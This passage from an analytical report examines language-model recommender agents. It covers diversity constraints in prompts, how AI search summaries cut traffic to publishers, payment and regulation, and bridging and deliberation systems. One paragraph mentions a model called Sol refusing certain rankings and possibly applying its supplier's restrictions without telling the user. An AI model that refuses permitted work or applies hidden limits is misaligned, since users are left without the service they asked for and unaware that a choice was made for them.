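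A language model could also create a bubble that studies of reordering would miss. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that language models analyse and summarise information as well as find it. Two people could receive the same article with different summaries, each written to suit its reader. Their source lists would look equally diverse, even though they had read different accounts of the same events.

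The paper also describes the opposite risk, that people who use the same model become more alike. It cites research in which prolonged use of a language model led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. If millions of people used agents built on one model, its tendency to favour news or left-leaning authors could affect all of them, whatever each had written in their statement. The paper recommends personalisation with explicit requirements for diversity.

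Such requirements can work, as the YouTube study shows, but their wording matters. "Whenever possible" leaves the amount of diversity up to the model. The policy researcher's request for at least one opposing item a week is easier to verify, because she or her agent can count the items in the record. Ma and colleagues warn that prompt instructions can be brittle and that hardly anyone has tested whether they keep working over long use, so being able to check is useful.

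The benefit of seeing more of the other side is less clear. Piccardi and colleagues cite one large field experiment in which exposure to opponents' content reduced polarisation and another in which it increased polarisation. An instruction to show fewer hostile posts has better support than one to show more opposing posts. An instruction can also combine the two by asking for opponents' arguments without the insults.

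### Who writes the constraint

In both main experiments, researchers decided what to promote and what to demote. The YouTube prompt allowed diversity only among "legitimate and fact-based viewpoints", and the model's output determined which viewpoints qualified. Most people would agree that a video denying a well-documented massacre does not qualify, but they would disagree about many other videos, as the human reviewers did.

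The X experiment raises the same difficulty. It treated opposition to bipartisanship as one of eight signs of a harmful post, but some people sincerely believe that their party should stop compromising. A post had to show at least four signs to count as harmful, which protects most expressions of that belief, but someone still had to choose the signs and the threshold.

A prompt that leaves out the constraint still affects which posts users see. Even an instruction as neutral as "Rank these posts" produced a stronger preference for polarising posts than a request for engaging ones. A company could also use the instruction to restore the old feed. When Pagan and colleagues asked for posts likely to attract likes, shares and comments, the models chose more negative posts and tolerated or preferred toxic ones. A single sentence was enough to reproduce some of the worst effects of an engagement-driven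 feed, even though the models had no record of engagement.

Model suppliers impose constraints too. Sol's refusals might protect some viewers from a feed of propaganda, but they would also frustrate a journalist who wanted to see what a committed partisan sees. She could switch to Qwen3.8 if she knew that the refusal came from the model and not from her agent's instructions. If a supplier's restrictions applied without notice, as they may have in Sol's ordinary rankings, she would not know she had a reason to switch.

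Users could write the constraints themselves. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that lets people reorder their feeds by 78 qualities, such as wisdom and usefulness. The Twitter users' stated preferences suggest that some people would use this freedom to exclude their opponents. The case for overriding their choices, for example to protect elections or prevent violence, would be stronger for a platform's main feed than for an agent someone runs at home.

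Most people never change their settings, so whoever writes the default has more influence than any individual user. In *Lecture II* (2024), Lazar expects that the platforms agents might replace are more likely than others to build those agents. If so, the platforms would also write the default.

A default prompt written in plain language is at least easier to inspect than a table of weights. Regulators could require companies to publish it, and users could object to particular words. They would still need to test it on the model in use, because its effect can vary by model. The same constraints reduced the chance of a conspiratorial or extreme video outranking another to 0.43 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.24 with Sol, and reading the prompt would not have revealed this difference.

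## Effects on publishers, creators and shared public debate

The instructions given to a recommender also affect the publishers and creators whose work it reads. If it summarises every article in full, the user may never open the articles, and many publishers earn money only when someone does.

The open web, meaning pages that anyone can publish and any program can fetch, depends on an informal exchange. Websites let search engines crawl them (copy their pages automatically), and the search engines send visitors in return. Visitors see advertisements or subscribe, and on sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit, some become contributors. No general contract requires either side to continue, so the exchange lasts only while both gain from it.

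### When an agent reads the page

A hypothetical local news site gets 100,000 visits a month and spends $3,500 on reporting. Advertising brings in $20 per thousand visits. One visit in 2,000 leads to a $40 subscription, which adds another $20 per thousand. Half of the visits come from people who then start using an agent.

| What the agent does | Visits | Income | Left after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
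| No agent | 100,000 | $4,000 | $500 |
| Summarises articles, and users still open one in ten | 55,000 | $2,200 | −$1,300 |
| Links to articles, and users open nine in ten | 95,000 | $3,800 | $300 |
| The same, and it brings 10,000 new visits | 105,000 | $4,200 | $700 |

The site needs 87,500 visits to cover its costs, so it survives if the agents' users open at least three-quarters of the articles they would have read before. The agents' own page requests don't help, because programs don't buy subscriptions and the site pays for the computing needed to serve each request.

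Research on news aggregators, which mostly send readers on to the articles, gives the last row some support. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) cites studies in which publishers lost traffic when Google News dropped Associated Press stories and when it became unavailable in Spain.

### Clicks from Google

Nearly all the evidence on how language models affect websites concerns search engines and chatbots that answer questions, not recommenders. The strongest study is a randomised experiment on Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that usually appear above the search results. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 American desktop Chrome users in January 2026 and followed them for two weeks. For some of them, a browser extension removed the overviews and moved the other results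 up.

| Type of search | Clicks to outside sites per search, overviews shown | Overviews removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| No overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| All searches | 0.52 | 0.64 |

Google's AI overviews reduced clicks to outside sites by 38% on searches that produced one, an estimate Agarwal and Sen later revised to 39.8%. Across all searches, the reduction was about 19%, because only around 42% produced an overview. Almost all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page, although those lower down may appear for different kinds of questions.

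Google replies that overviews make searching easier, encourage people to search more and send publishers better visitors, but the experiment supports none of these claims. People searched about as often with overviews as without them, and stayed about as long on the sites they visited. They rated their searches no easier and no more satisfying, though a survey after two weeks could miss a small time saving. Clicks on sponsored links did not change measurably.

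A third group used AI Mode, Google's conversational search. They made 0.36 outside clicks per search, but many left the study or found ways around the new interface, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Wikipedia lost a smaller share of its search traffic. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared about 500,000 English articles with their German versions, and a similar number with their French versions, before and after Google made AI Overviews standard in the United States in May 2024. By the end of that year, monthly search visits to the English articles had fallen by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French. They estimated the loss at about 100 million visits a month. A figure of about 15% that still circulates predates their October 2026 revision.

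About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on American readers was probably larger than the overall effect. If American readers accounted for the whole loss, their search visits fell by 12% to 14%.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study in which, by contrast, more people commented on Reddit, and wrote more comments, after Google's overviews arrived. Reddit has a data-sharing agreement with Google, and overviews often link to it. A site that overviews make much more visible may therefore gain, even while most sites lose.

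### Visits from chatbots

Chatbots are less likely than search engines to send people to other websites. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, studied the desktop browsing of American households from October 2024 to July 2025. People followed a link to an outside site in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Nearly three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit to an outside site from it.

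The comparison is uneven because someone who asks ChatGPT to draft an email does not need a website. The gap remained when the researchers compared the same households during similar kinds of browsing, but they could not see what anyone had typed.

ChatGPT also sent visits to different sites than Google did. The share going to advertising-funded sites was 27.5 percentage points smaller than Google's, while the share going to reference sites was 13.1 points larger and the share going to academic sites was 5.4 points larger. The local news site in the example would therefore fare worse than the preprint servers in the policy researcher's digest.

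The data predate much of ChatGPT's growth in search. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's, so a low referral rate now matters much more to publishers.

### Publishers' own losses

Google Search sent hundreds of publishers 40% fewer visits in July 2026 than a year earlier, according to data from Chartbeat, which measures publishers' traffic, reported in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). This figure includes losses from all causes, including changes in Google's ranking and in the news itself. Small publishers seem to have lost the most. AllMind's *Google Search referrals to the web have plummeted*, an aggregator's summary of other Chartbeat data, reports that referrals fell 60% for small publishers, 47% for medium ones and 22% for large ones. It also reports that publishers' total traffic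 fell only 6% between 2024 and 2025, which means many of them still reached readers in other ways.

Companies with a stake in the dispute report some of the largest declines. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told Britain's competition regulator that click rates had fallen by 89% in the worst cases. Ahrefs' *New Research* (2026), a press release from a marketing company, estimates a 58% lower click rate for top-ranking pages by comparing periods two years apart. Ziff Davis, which publishes technology and gaming sites, lost 37% of its Google referrals, according to Rijo's *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic* (2026). Overviews displayed its content 2.7 billion times, about ten times as often as people clicked through.

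Some losses began before Google launched overviews. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and that the company cut 21% of its staff. Overviews were available in the United States only in the last year of that period. Data from the marketing company Semrush, cited by AdExchanger, also provide some evidence of recovery. For search terms that produce overviews, the share of searches without a click fell from over 45% to 38% during 2025.

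### Credit for sources

Google's overviews cite their sources, but readers rarely click the citations. In the experiment by Agarwal and Sen, links inside overviews produced about 8% of all clicks.

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending queries and checked the resulting overviews against the pages they cited. At least half of those pages carried advertising, so their publishers lose money when nobody opens them. Nearly 30% of the cited domains did not appear on the first page of ordinary results, so overviews also draw on publishers that a reader would not have seen there.

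About 11% of the claims in overviews had no clear support in the cited pages. Some of those claims may have come from social media pages the researchers did not read, and if those pages supported all of them, the rate would fall to about 5%. A publisher can therefore lose a visit and be blamed for a claim it never made.

AI search systems cite a few sites disproportionately often. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, examined 366,000 citations from spring 2025, of which 9% were to news outlets. The 20 most-cited outlets received 67.3% of OpenAI's news citations, 31.9% of Google's and 28.5% of Perplexity's. Reuters received 22.8% of OpenAI's news citations. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) reports that AI search links to little-known sites less often than traditional search does.

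Shi and colleagues found that Google's referrals were about 3.5 times as concentrated as ChatGPT's on a standard index, which seems to contradict this. But they counted where people went, while the other two studies counted what the systems offered. Individual households did not spread their visits from ChatGPT more widely than their visits from Google, so ChatGPT's wider overall spread probably arose because different households followed links to different specialist sites.

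Liu and colleagues tested how quickly AI search services cite new articles and also found that some services favour their owners' sites. ByteDance's Doubao took 25.9% of its citations from ByteDance's own domains, 13.5 times the researchers' baseline, and Baidu's Wenxin similarly favoured Baidu's sites. A company that runs both a recommender and websites would have the same opportunity to favour its own sites.

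### From search to recommendation

A recommender may harm publishers less than an answer engine does. A summary can satisfy someone who asks Google when a shop closes, but the policy researcher asks for new papers because she wants to read some of them. In the data from Shi and colleagues, people browsing academic sites followed a link from ChatGPT in 12.9% of sessions, more than twice the overall rate.

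Whether a reader opens an article depends largely on how much the agent's digest tells her about it. One sentence explaining why it suits her gives her a reason to open it, while five paragraphs may replace it. The effect of length is inferred from web search, and testing it would require an experiment that varies the length of the descriptions and counts visits to the sources. An operator that earns money from the time people spend with its agent has a reason to write the longer version.

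Creators who depend on platforms for income face a further risk. Lazar and colleagues expect that if agents gather material from everywhere into one feed, platforms "would be likely to wither away" or change radically. That would weaken the companies they criticise, which also host people's videos and pay some creators a share of advertising revenue. A video maker whose viewers moved to agents would need another source of income before the platform shrank.

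### Blocking, payment and regulation

A publisher that blocks crawlers cannot stop a search engine from answering the same question with someone else's page. According to Stronach, in *Study*, Google has developed controls that let publishers keep their content out of its AI features, and planned to test them in Britain before offering them elsewhere. The competition lawyer Tim Cowen objects that the British rules provide no way for publishers to get paid and no clear means of enforcement. Agarwal and Sen add that publishers lose visits whether or not they opt out, because the AI overview itself draws readers away. Opting out might also affect a site's ordinary search ranking over time, though nobody yet knows how.

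Payment could replace some of the lost income if agents were charged for each item that replaces a visit, though publishers would have to trust the agent's operator to count honestly. Each visit to the invented news site is worth four cents. If the policy researcher's agent paid that much for each of the 15 items in her digest, it would add 60 cents a day to the $1.06 she spends on the model. If it paid for all 1,100 items it looked at, it would add $44. A charge for every page fetched would therefore push agents towards a few familiar sources, which would hurt small publishers.

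Licensing deals avoid the counting but favour publishers large enough to negotiate. Agarwal and Sen warn that licence fees also don't replace what a publisher gains from knowing its readers, such as the chance to turn an occasional visitor into a subscriber. They also warn that publishers could come to depend on Google for their income. If low payment leads good publishers to withdraw their work or stop producing it, the models will have worse material to draw on.

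The law has moved slowly. *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes stalled lawsuits over AI Overviews alongside Google's experiments with licensing and payment. In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, but the designation does not by itself entitle publishers to money.

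Regulators could also look at design. Agarwal and Sen suggest making links to sources much more prominent, since overviews reduced clicks only when they appeared at the top of the page. The equivalent for a recommender would be a short description with the link beside it.

### What others can see

An answer posted on the programming forum Stack Overflow stays available to everyone with the same problem, while a chatbot's answer reaches only the person who asked. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research showing that participation on Stack Overflow and the number of new questions fell after ChatGPT's launch.

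Private recommenders could have a similar effect on social media. Likes, replies and reposts show authors that someone noticed their work and help strangers find it. The Bluesky feed that runs from a living room depends entirely on these signals. If agents read on people's behalf, a friend who posts holiday photos may get fewer replies and eventually stop posting.

People would also find it harder to know what others have seen. A newspaper's front page gives a town common topics and lets readers assume that their neighbours have read the same news. That assumption helps people act together, for example against a plan to close a hospital. Lazar and colleagues criticise feeds that show only followed accounts, partly because they do little to direct collective attention. The criticism applies at least as strongly to their own proposal, in which each agent works from one person's statement.

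The loss is smaller than it sounds if the baseline is today's feeds, which already differ for every user. Public signals can also mislead. The engagement-based feed on Bluesky left people believing that their network was more hostile than it was. *The Rise of AI Search* found less variety in AI answers than in traditional search results, so people who never discuss the news might still receive much the same account of it without knowing that others had too.

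Lazar and colleagues treat reduced sociability as a matter of design, and an agent could be made more sociable. It could reserve three of the digest's 15 places for whatever most people in the user's town are reading, or show her a friend's post and suggest that she reply herself. The first option requires someone to count what the town is reading, so agents that keep their records private would have to share at least the totals.

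Incentives are a harder problem because a user gets the whole benefit of a digest that suits only her, while the harm from weakening public debate is shared by everyone. She can say in her statement that she wants better public debate, but that does not bring anyone else into it.

### Bridging and collective dialogue

Other proposals use language models to help people talk to one another. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas et al., 2024) discusses two at length: bridging systems, which promote ideas that appeal across divides, and collective dialogue systems, which let thousands of people deliberate at once.

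Suppose 800 people belong to one camp and 200 to another. One statement has the support of 90% of the larger camp and 10% of the smaller, or 740 people. Another has the support of 65% of each camp, or 650 people. Ranking by number of supporters puts the first, more divisive statement on top. A simple bridging rule instead multiplies the two camps' shares of support, which gives 0.09 for the divisive statement and 0.42 for the other, so the second statement ranks higher. X's Community Notes applies a more elaborate version of this idea.

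Polis is a collective dialogue system in which participants respond to a question, such as how a new minimum wage will affect a city. They write statements of up to 140 characters and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. They can't reply to one another directly, so they have little chance to quarrel. The software then groups people who vote alike and shows what each group thinks and where the groups agree.

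Goldberg and colleagues report that a thorough analysis of such a dialogue often takes dozens of hours, on top of recruiting participants and removing abuse and duplicates. Language models could do much of the sorting and summarising. They could also misstate what people said, as overviews sometimes do with their sources, so participants should be able to check a summary against the original statements.

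The main obstacle is getting institutions to act on the results, and cheaper analysis would not remove it. Many of these dialogues remain one-off experiments because staff change or politicians lose interest. Goldberg and colleagues cite evidence that public participation increases trust and engagement when it feeds into formal decisions. That evidence mostly comes from exercises such as participatory budgeting and deliberative polls, not from dialogues run by a language model.

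Because bridging rewards broad agreement, it would also rank a small group's serious complaint low if few people in the majority supported it. This makes bridging better suited to finding compromise than to ranking a news feed, where people sometimes need to hear what others would prefer to ignore.

A personal agent could help by telling its user that her city is holding a dialogue on a subject she cares about. But if it also voted for her, using what it knows of her views, the organisers would be measuring the agents' guesses, and she would miss the chance to change her mind after reading what her neighbours had written.
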